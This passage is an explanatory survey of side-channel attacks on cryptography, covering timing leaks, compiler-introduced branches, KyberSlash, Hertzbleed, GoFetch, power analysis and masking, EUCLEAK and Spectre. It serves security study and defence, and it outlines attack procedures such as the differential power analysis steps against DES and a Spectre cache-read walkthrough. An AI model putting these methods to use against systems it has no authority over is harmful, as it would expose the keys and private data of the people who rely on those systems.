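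Adjonyo and colleagues describe several kinds of tool. Formal tools can in principle prove that no secret affects the list, though they may raise many false alarms. Symbolic tools such as BINSEC/REL2 treat the secret as an unknown and explore a limited number of paths through the program, so their proofs hold only up to that limit. Dynamic tools such as TIMECOP run the program and track where the secret goes, so they can miss leaks in code that didn't run. Statistical tools measure the running time for different secrets. They can detect leaks that nobody thought to include in the definition, but they can't prove that there are none.

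Even a complete proof is about the list, not the timing. It applies to a real machine only if the machine runs the code that the tool checked and the secret can affect the timing only through the list. *A Survey of Microarchitectural Side-channel Vulnerabilities, Attacks and Defenses in Cryptography*, by Lou, Zhang and colleagues, describes these attacks as a chain in which the secret affects the program's behaviour and that behaviour affects the hardware. Constant-time code stops the secret from affecting the program's behaviour, but it gives no protection if the hardware responds to the secret value directly.

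### Compilers that put the branch back

Most programmers write in a language such as C, and a compiler translates their code into machine instructions. Compilers also rewrite code to make it faster or smaller, and a branch is sometimes faster than a mask.

In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) measured how often compilers introduce timing leaks. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six types of processor, using many versions of the two main free compilers, GCC and LLVM, and obtained 5,716 working binaries. In 7.5 percent of them, at least one branch depended on a secret, and in 6.4 percent, at least one memory address did. They tried to exclude leaks already in the source code, but did not try to establish how many of the new ones an attacker could exploit.

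One of the affected libraries was HACL*, whose developers had formally verified its source code. It contained a function much like the mask example above. LLVM's optimiser detected that the mask could only be all ones or all zeros, and replaced the arithmetic with a general instruction that selects one of two values. For some processors, LLVM then turned this instruction into a branch. For others, it calculated a memory address from the secret. Schneider and colleagues found more problems on less common processors, and older compilers seemed to introduce fewer of them. They reported their findings to the developers of five libraries, and the developers of two had supplied fixes by publication.

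PQShield, a cryptography company, found the same problem in the reference code for ML-KEM, formerly called Kyber. ML-KEM is the US standard method for agreeing on a key that should remain secure against quantum computers. Clang, LLVM's compiler for C, turned a masked operation into a branch under several common settings. That single branch was part of an operation taking more than 100,000 processor cycles, but PQShield's demonstration still recovered a key in under ten minutes on a laptop by timing the whole operation.

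The fix moved the masked operation into a separate file. Clang normally compiles one file at a time, so it could no longer detect that the mask had only two possible values. This works, but it depends on the current limits of the compiler's analysis. Such arrangements are fragile. When Schneider and colleagues made harmless-looking changes to safe code, the leaks came back.

A sturdier approach is to also prove that the compiler preserves security. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) does this for an ML-KEM implementation in Jasmin, a programming language for cryptography. The property preserved is security against an attacker who can submit ciphertexts of their choice. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that formally verified ML-KEM code is now available for several programming environments. Schneider and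 colleagues say that developers seldom use special compilers, which tend to support few processors, and that Linux distributions build their cryptographic libraries with ordinary compilers.

### KyberSlash

ML-KEM's reference code also broke the rule against using variable-time instructions on secret data. To turn a decrypted number t into one bit of the message, it calculated (2t + 1664)/3329, rounded down, and took the last bit. Division takes longer for some numbers than others on many processors, and t depends on the secret key.

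Compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with a faster multiplication, so a programmer who checked the compiled code might well have seen nothing wrong. But when asked for small code, as is common on embedded devices, GCC generally uses the division instruction. In *KyberSlash*, Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) exploited these divisions in two ways.

One attack using the division above recovered the key in all ten trials on a Raspberry Pi 2. Each trial took two to four hours and about 1.8 million decryptions.

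The other attack exploited ML-KEM's protection against malicious ciphertexts. After decrypting a ciphertext, the program encrypts the result and checks that it gets the same ciphertext back. If it doesn't, the program returns a fake key that the attacker can't tell from a real one. But this encryption step also contained divisions, and their timing showed whether the ciphertext had decrypted to the message the attacker expected, which revealed a little about the private key each time. On a small Arm Cortex-M4 processor, the attack succeeded in all ten trials within four minutes, using 24,576 decryptions.

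The maintainers of the affected libraries quickly released patches. According to Kudelski Security's *The KyberSlash vulnerability and the crystals-go library*, they wrote out the multiplication explicitly so that the compiler had no division to translate. In 1996, Kocher had already listed both division instructions and compiler optimisations as sources of timing leaks, so the danger was known, but the usual two-rule policy left it out.

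Bernstein and colleagues also extended Valgrind, a tool for finding program errors, to flag variable-time instructions that work on secrets. Adjonyo and colleagues tested 302 versions of 15 candidates for a new US post-quantum signature standard, and likewise had BINSEC/REL2 report multiplications and divisions. They reported the 26 most serious problems, and the developers had fixed five by the time of the paper. False alarms were a major obstacle. In a sample they checked by hand, 67 percent of TIMECOP's alerts were for code that did not break the constant-time rules, while every alert from the slower BINSEC/REL2 was genuine. But to make BINSEC/REL2 practical, they treated only one byte of the key as secret, so a candidate with no alerts might still leak.

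### Hertzbleed

Code can follow all three rules and still take varying amounts of time if the processor's clock changes speed. Modern processors adjust their clock frequency partly according to how much power they are using, and power use depends slightly on the data. The *Hertzbleed Attack* website gives the example of adding 23823 or 24436 to 2022. The same program uses the same number of cycles for both sums, but the length of those cycles may differ.

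The effect of a single addition is far too small to measure. In 2022, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues showed in *Hertzbleed* how to amplify it in SIKE, then a candidate for post-quantum key exchange. They constructed ciphertexts that made many thousands of operations all use more power or all use less, depending on whether a guess about one bit of the key was correct. This changed the clock speed enough for them to recover the whole key by remotely timing a constant-time implementation.

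Intel asked the researchers to delay publication, but neither Intel nor AMD planned to change its processors' microcode (their built-in software), according to the researchers' FAQ, which ePanorama reposted. Intel instead published advice for programmers and said it did not believe the attack "to be practical outside of a lab environment", in a bulletin quoted in Computing's *Hertzbleed vulnerability in AMD and Intel CPUs could leak cryptographic keys*. Cloudflare and Microsoft protected their versions of SIKE, which made them 5 and 11 percent slower, respectively, according to the Pwnie Awards' *The 2022 Pwnie Winner For Best Cryptographic Attack* (2022).

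Mathematicians later broke SIKE by other means, so it is no longer worth protecting from the demonstrated attack, but the clock behaviour the attack exploited remains. Intel's doubts are reasonable to the extent that an attack on another algorithm needs a similar way to amplify one bit of the key, which that algorithm may not offer.

### GoFetch

Processors also try to save time by prefetching, or loading data into the cache before a program requests it. Most prefetchers predict the next address from the addresses a program has already used. Many Apple processors have one that also examines the data itself. If a value in the cache looks like a memory address, the prefetcher loads whatever is stored at that address.

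Constant-time code never uses a secret as an address, but this prefetcher can do so anyway. In *GoFetch* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues chose inputs so that a value inside the calculation would look like an address only if a guess about the key was right. They then checked the cache to see whether the prefetcher had reacted. They extracted keys from constant-time implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, Kyber and Dilithium, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attacking program has to run on the same machine as its victim.

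No patch can remove the prefetcher from existing chips, the journalist Dan Goodin reported. GBHackers' *GoFetch Side-Channel Attack Impact Apple CPUs* summarises the first reactions. Apple said it was investigating. Go's cryptography maintainers rated the problem low severity, and OpenSSL replied that attacks from the same machine were outside its threat model. The team behind Kyber and Dilithium suggested running cryptography on the slower Icestorm cores of Apple's chips, which lack this prefetcher, until new hardware could solve the problem. In December 2024, the researchers added on the *GoFetch* website that they had found new ways to leak data through a similar prefetcher in Intel processors.

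OpenSSL's position is consistent, but it leaves anyone who runs the library on a shared machine to deal with the problem. These users need to know that OpenSSL doesn't promise its constant-time code will protect them there.

### Processor modes that promise data-independent timing

Programmers can't follow a rule about variable-time instructions unless manufacturers tell them which ones those are. Arm and Intel therefore publish lists of instructions and offer a mode in which the listed instructions take an amount of time that does not depend on the data. A program can switch on Arm's mode, DIT (data-independent timing), by setting a single bit. Intel's mode, DOITM, requires the operating system to change a protected setting.

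The modes' guarantees cover only the listed instructions. Code still has to avoid branches and memory addresses that depend on secrets. Neither list includes division, so the modes would not have prevented KyberSlash. They can help against GoFetch on some chips. Setting Arm's bit turns off the prefetcher on Apple's M3 processors but not on the M1 or M2.

Software running in this mode loses the speed that the disabled features would have provided. The slowdown therefore varies between processors, and Intel has warned that it may be considerably larger on future models. Using the mode only during cryptographic work limits the slowdown, but on Intel machines the operating system has to help each time the mode is switched on or off.

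These guarantees do not cover Hertzbleed, because they apply to the number of cycles an instruction takes and not to the length of each cycle. For Hertzbleed, Intel refers programmers to the defences against attackers who measure a chip's power consumption directly.

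## Power and electromagnetic attacks on chips, and masking

Engineers developed those defences largely for smartcards, because the maker of a bank card has to expect that a thief will attack the card in a laboratory. Makers of ordinary processors often treat physical attacks as out of scope.

Governments had faced similar leaks for decades. According to *Side Channels*, around the Second World War Bell sold the US government a machine that encrypted telegraph messages by mixing them with a random tape, but the original message leaked into the encrypted one. In 1960, scientists in the British security service noticed a faint unencrypted signal in the French embassy's encrypted traffic and built equipment to read it. The military study of such emissions, known as TEMPEST, stayed mostly secret. NATO had standards for it by 1980 but declassified them only in 2000. The public learned of the problem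 in 1985, when the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck described how to use a modified television to reconstruct the picture on a distant computer screen.

### Differential power analysis

In June 1998, Kocher (1998) announced a new attack that had worked on every smartcard his team had tried. According to *Side Channels*, this delayed the use of smartcards in banking and elsewhere by two to three years. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun published the full account, *Differential Power Analysis*, in 1999, by which time they had extracted keys from almost 50 products.

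The attacker puts a small resistor in the card's power line and records the voltage across it, which shows how much current the chip draws. Suitable recording equipment cost less than $400 at the time. Engineers call the recording of one operation a trace. A one-millisecond operation sampled five million times a second gives a trace of 5,000 points.

An attacker can sometimes learn key bits from a single trace. If a program branches on a bit of the key, the two branches run different instructions, and the attacker may be able to see which one ran. Code without secret-dependent branches avoids most of this leakage, but differential power analysis still works on it because it relies on the much smaller effect that the data itself has on the trace.

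Kocher and colleagues demonstrated it on DES, then the standard cipher for bulk data. DES has a 56-bit key and works in 16 rounds. In each round, eight lookup tables each combine six bits of the key with six bits of data. The attack on one table goes as follows:

1. Record the traces of, say, 1,000 encryptions, along with the encrypted outputs. The attacker doesn't need the original messages.
2. Guess the six key bits that enter the table in the last round. There are 64 possibilities.
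3. For each output, use the guess to calculate one bit that the chip must have handled just before that round.
4. Sort the traces into two piles, according to whether the calculated bit is 0 or 1.
5. Average each pile point by point and subtract one average from the other.

If the guess is right, the chip handled a 0 in one pile and a 1 in the other, so the difference has spikes where the chip used that bit. If the guess is wrong, the calculated bit is right only about half the time, so the piles are split almost at random and the difference is close to flat.

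The attacker does this for each of the eight tables, which takes 8 × 64 = 512 guesses and gives 48 bits of the key. Trying every combination of the other eight bits takes at most 256 more guesses. Searching for the whole key at once would take up to 2⁵⁶ guesses, or about 72 quadrillion.

The spikes can be small: on one card, Kocher and colleagues measured a spike of about 40 microamps, several times smaller than the normal variation at that point in the trace. Suppose the variation has a standard deviation of 200 microamps. With 1,000 traces, the difference between the two averages has a random error of about 13 microamps. With 10,000 traces, the error falls to about 4 microamps, by the same averaging rule as for timing, and the spike is clear.

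An attacker who can practise on an identical device needs far fewer traces from the real one. *Differential Power Analysis* mentions such an attack that found DES keys from fewer than 15 traces on most smartcards. Tampere University's course notes, *Side-channel and fault attacks (advanced)*, point out that these attacks still work on a device that limits how often anyone can repeat an operation.

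### Why ordinary circuits leak

A chip represents bits as voltages on its wires. Raising a wire from 0 to 1 takes charge from the power supply, and lowering it lets the charge drain away. A wire that keeps its value takes almost none. The current therefore depends on which bits change, and a changing current also produces an electromagnetic field that a probe near the chip can pick up. Replacing 00000000 with 11111111 moves more charge than replacing it with 00000001, even if both take exactly the same time. (Hertzbleed relies on the same effect, but the attacker sees it through the clock speed.)

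Designers can try to make a chip draw the same current for a 0 as for a 1. For example, they can give every bit two wires and arrange the circuit so that exactly one of the pair rises at each step, whatever the bit is. This would work if the wires were identical, but no two wires on a real chip have exactly the same length, neighbours and transistors, so a small difference in current remains. Kocher and colleagues thought that such measures generally could not reduce the signal to zero, and that an attacker with unlimited traces would still succeed.

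This argument is about ordinary circuits and doesn't prove that every conceivable computer must leak. But any machine has to represent 0 and 1 by different physical states. The designer can't remove that difference, only make it harder to detect from outside.

Hiding the signal can work well. Communications of the ACM's *Thwarting Side-Channel Attacks* describes a 2020 design from Purdue University that puts a power regulator on the chip, between the cryptographic circuit and the pins an attacker can reach. According to the Purdue team, a neural network trained to find keys could no longer distinguish the signal from noise. But the regulator raised power use by 50 percent while the circuit was running and made the chip larger.

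Kocher and colleagues concluded that the only reliable solution was to design cryptographic systems on the assumption that the hardware leaks. They suggested, among other things, hashing the key between transactions, so that partial knowledge of the old key reveals almost nothing about the new one. Masking starts from the same assumption, but it also protects the key during a single operation.

### Splitting a secret into shares

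To mask a secret bit s, the chip picks a random bit r and stores two shares, r and s XOR r. XORing the shares gives back s, but each share on its own is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whatever s is. The chip picks a new r for every operation.

| Secret bit | Possible pairs of shares | Number of ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 | 0 or 2 |
| 1 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 |

Suppose an attacker sorts the traces by a correct guess of s, as in the attack on DES. When the chip handles either share, the two piles have the same average current, so there is no spike. Adding the current for both shares doesn't help either, because the average number of ones in the two shares is 1 whether s is 0 or 1.

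The chip still leaks information about s, though, because the number of ones switches between 0 and 2 if s is 0 and never changes if s is 1. The attacker can compare how much the current varies in the two piles instead of comparing the averages. Kocher and colleagues had already warned of attacks that combine several points of a trace, which they called high-order differential power analysis. Designers can respond by using three or more shares, so that the attacker has to combine more points.

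### Computing on shares

A chip must also calculate with the shares, without ever putting the secret back together. XOR is easy, because the chip can XOR the shares separately. AND is harder. If x is split into x₁ and x₂, and y into y₁ and y₂, then

x AND y = x₁y₁ ⊕ x₁y₂ ⊕ x₂y₁ ⊕ x₂y₂

where ⊕ is XOR and writing two bits together means AND. Simply adding up these four terms would be unsafe. For instance, x₁y₁ ⊕ x₁y₂ equals x₁y, so a wire carrying it would reveal something about the secret y.

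In *Private Circuits* (2003), Ishai, Sahai and Wagner showed how to avoid this with fresh random bits. With two shares, the circuit picks a random bit r and calculates

z₁ = x₁y₁ ⊕ r
z₂ = ((r ⊕ x₁y₂) ⊕ x₂y₁) ⊕ x₂y₂

The two r's cancel, so z₁ ⊕ z₂ is the right answer. The brackets matter because they ensure that r masks the running total before the total combines terms that would leak secret information.

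Ishai, Sahai and Wagner proved that an attacker who can read the exact values of any t wires in the circuit, where t is a fixed number, learns nothing about the secret if the circuit uses enough shares. The proof shows that someone who doesn't know the secret could generate values for those t wires with exactly the right probabilities, so the attacker learns nothing new by reading them. Their original construction used 2t + 1 shares, and later ones use t + 1.

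Within that model, masking eliminates the leak. But a power trace contains a noisy mixture of the values on all the wires, rather than the exact values of a few.

### How the number of traces grows

Without masking, an attacker needs about (s/d)² traces by the averaging rule, where d is the signal and s is the noise. If masking splits a value into two shares, the attacker can subtract the average from each share's measurement and multiply the results. The product has a signal of about d² and noise of about s², so the attack needs about (s/d)⁴ traces. With k shares, it needs about (s/d)²ᵏ.

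The same rule in bits is simpler. If each share leaks λ bits per trace, the attacker needs on the order of

n ≈ 1/λᵏ

traces, times a constant. With a leak of 0.01 bits per share, an unmasked secret needs about 100 traces, two shares need about 10,000, and three need about a million. If a card performs ten operations a second, recording them takes ten seconds, 17 minutes and 28 hours respectively.

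The number of measurements an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares, while the size of the circuit grows much more slowly. With k shares, the method of Ishai, Sahai and Wagner uses k² ANDs for each AND in the original circuit, so going from two shares to three raises the number from four to nine.

But the calculation only works if the measurements are noisy. If each share leaks half a bit, an attacker needs only about eight traces to recover a secret split into three shares. If the attacker can read every share perfectly, one trace is enough, however many shares there are.

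Chari, Jutla, Rao and Rohatgi proved in 1999 that the number of measurements an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares, but only for a bit that a device stores without computing on it. Prouff and Rivain (2013) extended the result to whole calculations but assumed that some parts of the circuit did not leak. Duc, Dziembowski and Faust (2014) removed this assumption by proving that a sufficiently noisy measurement gives an attacker no more information than reading each wire exactly with a small probability. An attacker who reads wires at random will seldom get enough of them to learn anything, so the proof from *Private Circuits* applies.

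### When shares do not leak separately

These proofs assume that each share leaks independently and that the chip keeps producing fresh random bits. Real chips can violate both assumptions. If the random number generator repeats itself or becomes predictable, the shares stop hiding the secret. Running the generator can also take a lot of resources, and some masking schemes for secret-key ciphers need vast amounts of randomness, according to the Tampere University notes.

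Independence is easy to break by accident. If a program stores one share in a register and then overwrites it with the other, the current depends on which bits of the register change. Those are the bits where the two shares differ. The XOR of the shares is the secret, so a single measurement now depends directly on the secret.

Glitches cause a similar problem. Signals reach a logic gate at slightly different times, so its output may flip back and forth before it settles. In the formula for z₂, r is supposed to scramble x₁y₂ before x₂y₁ arrives. If r arrives late, the circuit briefly calculates x₁y₂ ⊕ x₂y₁ instead. This is always 0 if x and y are both 0, and otherwise it is 1 half the time. The proof about wires is still correct, but it covers only the values the wires settle on. Mangard, Pramstaller and Oswald used glitches in 2005 to attack masked AES chips. Designers can protect against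 glitches with threshold implementations, which divide the circuit so that no part receives all the shares of a value.

Adding shares can also make each share easier to measure. In the method of Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, a circuit with k shares uses each share about k times for every AND gate. An attacker can average the measurements of these uses within one trace, which reduces the noise that masking depends on. Battistello, Coron, Prouff and Zeitoun described such attacks in 2016 and proposed ways to refresh the shares between uses.

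Masking still makes attacks much harder in practice. According to the Tampere University notes, an attack needs a few dozen traces on unprotected hardware and up to millions on protected hardware. But attackers have better tools than in 1999. Communications of the ACM describes neural networks that combine information from many points of a trace, which helps them get around masks and dummy operations. These networks are unreliable, though, and often fail on traces unlike those they trained on.

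### Leakage tests

Laboratories often check for leaks with a statistical test that Goodwill, Jun, Jaffe and Rohatgi proposed in 2011. They record one set of traces with the same input every time and another with random inputs. Then, for every point in the trace, they calculate

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average of each set at that point, s its standard deviation and n the number of traces. A result above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as evidence of a leak. A point that doesn't leak gives a result outside these limits only about once in 150,000 tests.

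The test is quick and doesn't require the laboratory to think of an attack, but whether a device passes depends on how many traces the laboratory records. Suppose the input shifts the average by one hundredth of the standard deviation. With 10,000 traces in each set, t is about 0.7 and the device passes, but with a million, t is about 7 and it fails.

The basic version compares only averages, so it can also miss the leak from a device with two shares. That leak shows up in the variation, and laboratories have to run further tests to detect it. Failing the test doesn't mean that anyone can recover the key, either.

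Random delays can mislead testers because they misalign the traces, which blurs the spikes. Kocher and colleagues knew of several vulnerable products that had passed reviews for roughly this reason. They advised making it possible to switch off random timing during certification tests.

### How certifiers score an attack

No test can show that a chip is free of leaks, so smartcard certifiers assess how much effort an attack takes. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, an independent laboratory attacks the chip and a government body issues the certificate. The scheme grades resistance to attack from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

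Under European guidance for smartcards, laboratories score each successful attack by the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and number of sample chips it requires. The total includes points for both finding the attack and repeating it. For the top grade, every successful attack must score at least 31 points.

A certified chip may therefore still leak. Its certificate means that the laboratory found no attack practical enough to matter, using the methods it knew at the time. Those methods improve, and the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, limits such certificates to five years.

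### EUCLEAK

Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab found a flaw that this system had missed for 14 years (*EUCLEAK*, 2024). It was in software that Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips, supplied with its products. Between 2010 and 2024, chips with this software went through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

One of those chips was in the YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove their identity when they log in to a website. The website sends a challenge and the key signs it using an algorithm called ECDSA. For each signature, the chip picks a new random number k and calculates

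s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

Here d is the private key. The attacker knows N, the signature (r and s) and the message hash h. If the attacker also learns k for just one signature, they can calculate d.

The leak was in the calculation of k⁻¹, the inverse of k. Infineon used Euclid's method, which divides N by k, then divides k by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is zero. The number of divisions depends on k. With N = 31, for example, 7 takes three divisions, with quotients 4, 2 and 3, while 12 takes five, with quotients 2, 1, 1, 2 and 2. Anyone who knows all the quotients can work backwards to k. Infineon's chips spent longer on some divisions than on others, and an electromagnetic probe close to the chip picked up the difference.

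Infineon had protected k by multiplying it by a random 32-bit number before inverting it. Roche recovered the product from the timing of the divisions and then searched for the random number, which had only about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for an ordinary computer to try. The attack did not need to average thousands of traces, which would not have worked because the chip used a new k and a new random number for each signature.

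An attacker has to open the case of the key and record signatures for a few minutes. The equipment costs about €10,000. The analysis took Roche about 24 hours, but Roche thought better software could do it in less than an hour. The attacker can then log in as the victim without the key, but usually also needs the victim's password. Each account requires a separate recording.

It's unclear why the evaluators missed the flaw. The laboratories had the source code, whereas Roche had to work out the method from the signals, and noticed early on that the inversion time varied. The evaluators may have thought the variation was harmless. Roche quotes a 2020 paper that described Euclid's method as considered safe for this purpose, since nobody had published an attack on it. Roche's first attempt also failed, because the leak found in 2022 didn't give enough information. Roche closed the project in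 2023, then returned to it in 2024 and found further leaks in the division routine.

Much of the effort in such an attack goes into finding it, and publication makes it easier for everyone else. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how, after Roche published the attack, a team at the security company NCC Group reproduced it in two weeks with equipment made in its own laboratory.

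### How vendors and certifiers responded

Roche told Infineon about the flaw in April 2024, and by July the company had a working patch. The patch made the random multiplier as long as the numbers in the calculation, typically 256 bits instead of 32, so that nobody could find it by trying every value. Infineon did not switch to an inversion that always takes the same time. STMicroelectronics, a competitor, said its certified products already used one and were not affected.

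The patch did little for devices already in use, since most can't receive new cryptographic software. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, moved to its own software for keys shipped from May 2024. It rated the flaw as moderate, with a severity of 4.9 out of 10, and said it had no replacement programme for older keys (*Security Advisory YSA-2024-03*, 2024). Yubico doesn't allow updates to the keys' built-in software, on the grounds that updates can introduce new vulnerabilities. Swissbit gave the same severity for its own security keys, some of which used the Infineon software (*Security Advisory SB-2024-01*, 2024).

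This seems a reasonable judgement for most owners. NinjaLab also advises people to keep using affected keys, because they protect against phishing, which is far more common than theft by someone with an oscilloscope. The judgement is less reassuring for someone whom a well-funded attacker might target individually. Such users can reduce the risk by keeping hold of the key and quickly removing a lost one from their accounts. Websites can help by checking the counter in each login, which would reveal a copy once both it and the original had been used.

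The BSI first checked identity documents and found that German passports and identity cards were not vulnerable, because none combined Infineon's chips with Infineon's cryptographic software, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*. It then issued new certificates for three Infineon TPMs, the security chips in many computers, with patched software. In heise online's *EUCLEAK*, a BSI spokesperson said that some other products could receive updates and others might need "to be handled in accordance with risk management".

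The old software still appears in new certificates. In the March 2025 talk *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2025) showed nine new AVA_VAN.5 certificates for Infineon chips and labelled each "Vulnerable ECC Library". Roche also said that Infineon had still made no public statement.

BSI (2025) issued another certificate that July, valid until 2030, for four versions of the cryptographic software. Three of them are on Roche's list of affected versions, and only the fourth is on the list of new ones. In June, BSI (2025) had certified a related chip with two of the same older versions.

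The BSI didn't necessarily certify a chip that anyone can attack. The July report states that no attack with high attack potential succeeded, provided that customers follow all of Infineon's instructions. The manuals for the three older versions date from August 2024, just after Infineon finished its patch, so they may include instructions for avoiding the vulnerable calculation. But Infineon gives those manuals only to its customers. Someone who buys a finished product can't tell from the chip's certificate whether the product's maker chose the patched version or followed the instructions for an older one.

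European standards bodies still use the same grades. The standards planned for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would require outside evaluation of security chips at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5, with one exception at AVA_VAN.3, according to CEN-CENELEC's presentation *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025). The industry association Eurosmart also has new certified requirements for these chips, and Infineon helped sponsor them. Eurosmart's *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026) says the next revision will include the Act's essential requirements.

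## Spectre and the processors that still leak

An attacker needs a probe close to a chip to measure its electromagnetic field, but on a shared computer the attacker may only need to run a program. Cloud servers run many customers' programs on the same processor, and browsers run code from the websites a user visits. In January 2018, researchers revealed that such code could read secrets it had no permission to access, by exploiting techniques processors use to run faster.

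Horn (2018), of Google's Project Zero, listed three variants of the problem, which the team had reported to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. The first two became known as Spectre and the third as Meltdown. Manufacturers and programmers have issued many fixes since then, but in 2026 researchers again read protected memory on machines with all the standard defences switched on.

### How a Spectre attack works

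A processor can run hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch one value from main memory. If a program's next step depends on that value, the processor uses what happened at that point before to predict which path the program will take, and continues along it, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other path.

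But it doesn't undo everything. As *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) explains, any data that the processor fetched on the wrong path stays in the cache.

Suppose a program contains the following check. Trail of Bits' *An accessible overview of Meltdown and Spectre, Part 2* (2018) uses a similar example, with an array whose valid positions run from 0 to 255.

```
if (x < length)
    y = table[64 * data[x]];
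```

The attacker chooses x. The array `data` has 256 one-byte entries, so `length` is 256 and the check rejects any x above 255. A secret byte with the value 75 lies 4,000 places after the start of `data`.

1. The attacker runs the code many times with valid values of x, so the processor learns to expect that the check will pass.
2. The attacker pushes `length` and `table` out of the cache and sets x to 4,000.
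3. While the processor waits for `length` to arrive from main memory, it predicts that the check will pass. It reads the secret, 75, and then reads position 64 × 75 = 4,800 of the table. This brings the table's block number 75 into the cache.
4. The value of `length` arrives. The processor finds that 4,000 is too large and discards both the secret and y, but the block stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read from each of the table's 256 blocks. Only block 75 is fast, so the secret is 75.

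The last step is the same kind of measurement as in Saltzer's password story, with a block in the cache instead of a page in memory. The attacker can then set x to 4,001 and read the next byte.

The program has no bug in the usual sense, since it checks every position before using it. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) warned in *Spectre Attacks* that speculative execution undermines many defences that depend on programs behaving as written, including the separation between processes and the countermeasures to cache timing. Constant-time code can follow all its rules on the correct path and still break them on a path that the processor takes by mistake. Kocher and colleagues also wrote a JavaScript version of the attack that read memory belonging to the browser. Trail of Bits gave the example of a website in one tab reading a password that the user is typing into another.

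The second variant uses indirect branches, where the program jumps to an address it has calculated or looked up. The processor predicts this address too. An attacker can train the predictor so that the kernel, the core of the operating system, briefly runs code at an address the attacker chooses. This code, which researchers call a disclosure gadget, reads a secret and leaves a trace in the cache.

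### Why hardware could close Meltdown but not Spectre

In a Meltdown attack, the attacker's own program tries to read the kernel's memory. The processor blocks the read, but affected chips pass the value to the next few instructions before the block takes effect, which gives those instructions time to leave a trace.

According to *SafeSpec* (2018), Windows, Linux and macOS all worked around this by removing the kernel's memory from a program's address space, the set of addresses it can use, whenever the program is running. Dave Hansen, an Intel engineer who worked on the Linux version, reported a typical slowdown of about 5 percent and a worst case of roughly 30 percent. Later processors don't pass on the forbidden value, so they don't need the workaround.

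That repair does not stop Spectre. In the example above, the program that reads the secret is allowed to read it, so an earlier permission check would not block the read. The predictor and the cache also work as designed. The leak comes from their combination, and nearly every fast processor has both. The Linux kernel documentation's *Spectre Side Channels* lists chips from Intel, AMD, IBM, Arm and Apple as vulnerable.

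### The argument that software cannot fix it

Browser makers had relied on JavaScript to keep websites apart, because the language gives a script no way to refer to memory that isn't its own. McIlroy and colleagues at Google, who worked on Chrome's JavaScript engine, spent much of 2018 trying to restore this protection. They concluded in *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) that software could not do it on existing processors.

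One proposed way to hide the leak is to give scripts less precise clocks. This fails because attackers can recover the precision of some coarse clocks, find other clocks that nobody thought to restrict, or build their own from memory that two threads share. More fundamentally, an attacker can amplify a tiny difference in time until even a poor clock can measure it. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* describes a later attack of this sort that worked in Safari and Chrome.

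They also tried to make the code safe on mispredicted paths. A mask works better for this than a check that uses a branch, which doesn't help because the processor may predict the branch wrongly. In the example, the program could replace x with `x & 255`, which keeps only the last eight bits. An x of 4,000 then becomes 160, a valid position, whatever the processor predicts.

McIlroy and colleagues proved one such defence correct in a mathematical model of a speculating processor. But real processors also speculate in ways the model left out. In variant 4, which researchers disclosed later in 2018, the processor wrongly predicts that a read does not depend on a recent write and so uses an out-of-date value. McIlroy's team found no workable software defence against it and concluded that a script could read everything in its own address space, regardless of what its programming language allowed.

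Processor makers supplied a switch for variant 4. According to *ConTExT* (2019), Intel added it through a microcode update, and AMD supports it too. The switch turns off the processor optimisation that variant 4 exploits, so it is consistent with the Google team's argument that software needed help from the hardware.

### Moving secrets into separate processes

Chrome uses site isolation, which gives each website its own process, to keep other sites' secrets out of the memory a malicious script can read. A malicious page may still read all the memory of its process, but that memory should contain only its own data.

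Google switched this on for nearly all desktop users in 2018 and estimated that the extra processes increased Chrome's memory use by 10 to 13 percent. Phones have less memory, so Chrome on Android initially isolated only websites where people log in, and only on devices with enough memory.

Site isolation reduces what a Spectre attack can reach, but doesn't stop the attack within a process. It also depends on the boundary between processes. Because processes share the processor's caches and branch predictor and rely on the same kernel, the processor and the operating system need their own defences.

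### Fences, retpolines and barriers

The simplest of these defences is a fence, an instruction that makes the processor wait until it knows whether a check has passed. Intel recommended placing one after vulnerable checks. Engineers working on the LLVM compiler measured the effect of protecting every such check in a large server program. Fences reduced the number of requests the program could handle by 62 percent, while speculative load hardening, a form of masking, reduced it by 29 percent.

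Programmers therefore usually protect only the checks that look dangerous, and they can miss some. *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) describes a leak that a compiler can introduce. When two blocks of code never run in the same pass, the compiler uses one register for a trusted address in one block and for a number the attacker controls in the other. If the processor mispredicts both branches, it runs both blocks and treats the attacker's number as an address. The kernel's defences do not cover this case, because neither branch checks that number.

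Fences also protect only the program that contains them. *Spectre Returns! Speculation Attacks using the Return Stack Buffer* (2018) points out that an attacker who writes the program can leave them out.

Google invented the retpoline to protect indirect branches. It replaces the jump with a return instruction, which normally takes a program back to where it was before it called a function. The processor predicts returns from a separate list of recent calls. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) explains that the retpoline first makes a call that puts the address of an endless loop at the top of this list. The processor speculates harmlessly in the loop until it has the real destination. The developers who added retpolines to LLVM reported a slowdown of about 2 percent for programs that call the Linux kernel very often, but 10 to 50 percent in small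 tests full of indirect branches.

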